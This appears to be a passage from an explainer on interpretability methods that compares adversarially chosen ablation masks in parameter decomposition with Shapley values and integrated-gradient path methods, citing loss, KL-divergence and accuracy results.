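About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. The loss was 2.71 for the original model, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance.

Chosen masks did far more damage the longer the optimiser searched.

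| Optimiser steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, guessing uniformly over this model's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8. So removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents ruins the model's predictions, and you can't detect this from the random-mask loss of 2.84.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not aim for complete robustness. In the example with 100 subcomponents, the contributions could be random interference that differs from input to input, and an unrestricted optimiser would still exploit it. Their test therefore uses the same random amounts r for all sequences in a batch, so that a damaging mask has to work on many inputs. They leave open how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging by the ablations someone plans to make.

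The method also requires a large network to predict the importances. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model itself.

The method's value in larger models is in doubt. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models. To test the resulting components, they showed a language model four texts on which one component was active and one text on which another was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded 37% of the time for components from GPT-2 small, but 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. Their own method, which trains components to reproduce the matrix's immediate output and uses no ablation losses, reached 68%, 62% and 57% respectively.

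Cao and colleagues also deleted components from the weights to change a chosen feature of the activations. In Qwen-3-8B, components from the adversarial method were no better targeted than random ones, while components from Cao and colleagues' own method were 6.7 times better targeted than random ones. These tests cover single matrices in deep networks, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of a shallow network together. It is therefore still unclear how well the full method would scale.

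### Random masks compared with paths

Shapley values are closely related to integrated gradients on a shared path, which average the slope of the loss with respect to each component's gate as all the gates close together. The Shapley value of component i is instead the average effect of removing i when every other component is kept with probability α, averaged over α from 0 to 1.

Shapley values and integrated gradients differ when the loss is curved in a single gate. For the loss 1 − ab², where a and b are the gates of two components, removing either component raises the loss by 1, and both Shapley values are ½. Integrated gradients assigns 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to the second, because slightly weakening the second raises the loss more. Every on/off mask corresponds to an ablation, so on/off masks suit questions about ablation better.

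Shapley values also work with any measure of performance, including accuracy, which path methods can't use. Ghorbani and Zou compared them with neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons and took about as many passes through the network. Removing 30 filters chosen by Shapley value reduced Inception-v3 to random guessing, while conductance required removing twice as many. They also removed the filters with the most harmful scores from a gender classifier that made more errors on Black women's faces. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 84.9% to 91.7% with Shapley values, and to 88.7% with conductance, which removed many more filters.

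If a rough ranking is enough, a shared path takes far less compute than random removal orders. EAP-IG scores every edge of GPT-2 small in five forward and backward passes, whereas 100 random orders for its 144 heads alone take up to 14,400 forward passes per batch. In the redundant pair, each order gives a drop of 0 or 1, so the average over 100 orders estimates the true value of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.05.

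The scores also depend on how many components the masks keep. In the redundant pair, each component's average effect is the probability that the other one is missing.

| Probability of keeping each component | Masks that remove both | Score of each component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.9 |

Random masks that keep 90% of the components leave the network close to its normal state, but only about one in a thousand removes a given set of three redundant components together. Masks that keep half the components reveal such redundancy much sooner, but they measure the network in states it wasn't trained to work in. Ghorbani and Zou's early-stopping rule works because a network with few filters left performs so badly that removing more hardly changes its performance.

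Ghorbani and Zou trained a second copy of the gender classifier with dropout, switching off each filter with probability ½ at every training step. Its filters had Shapley values closer to zero than those in the original, and it tolerated the removal of almost half of them, starting with the lowest-valued. Removing the 30 highest-valued filters still ruined its performance.
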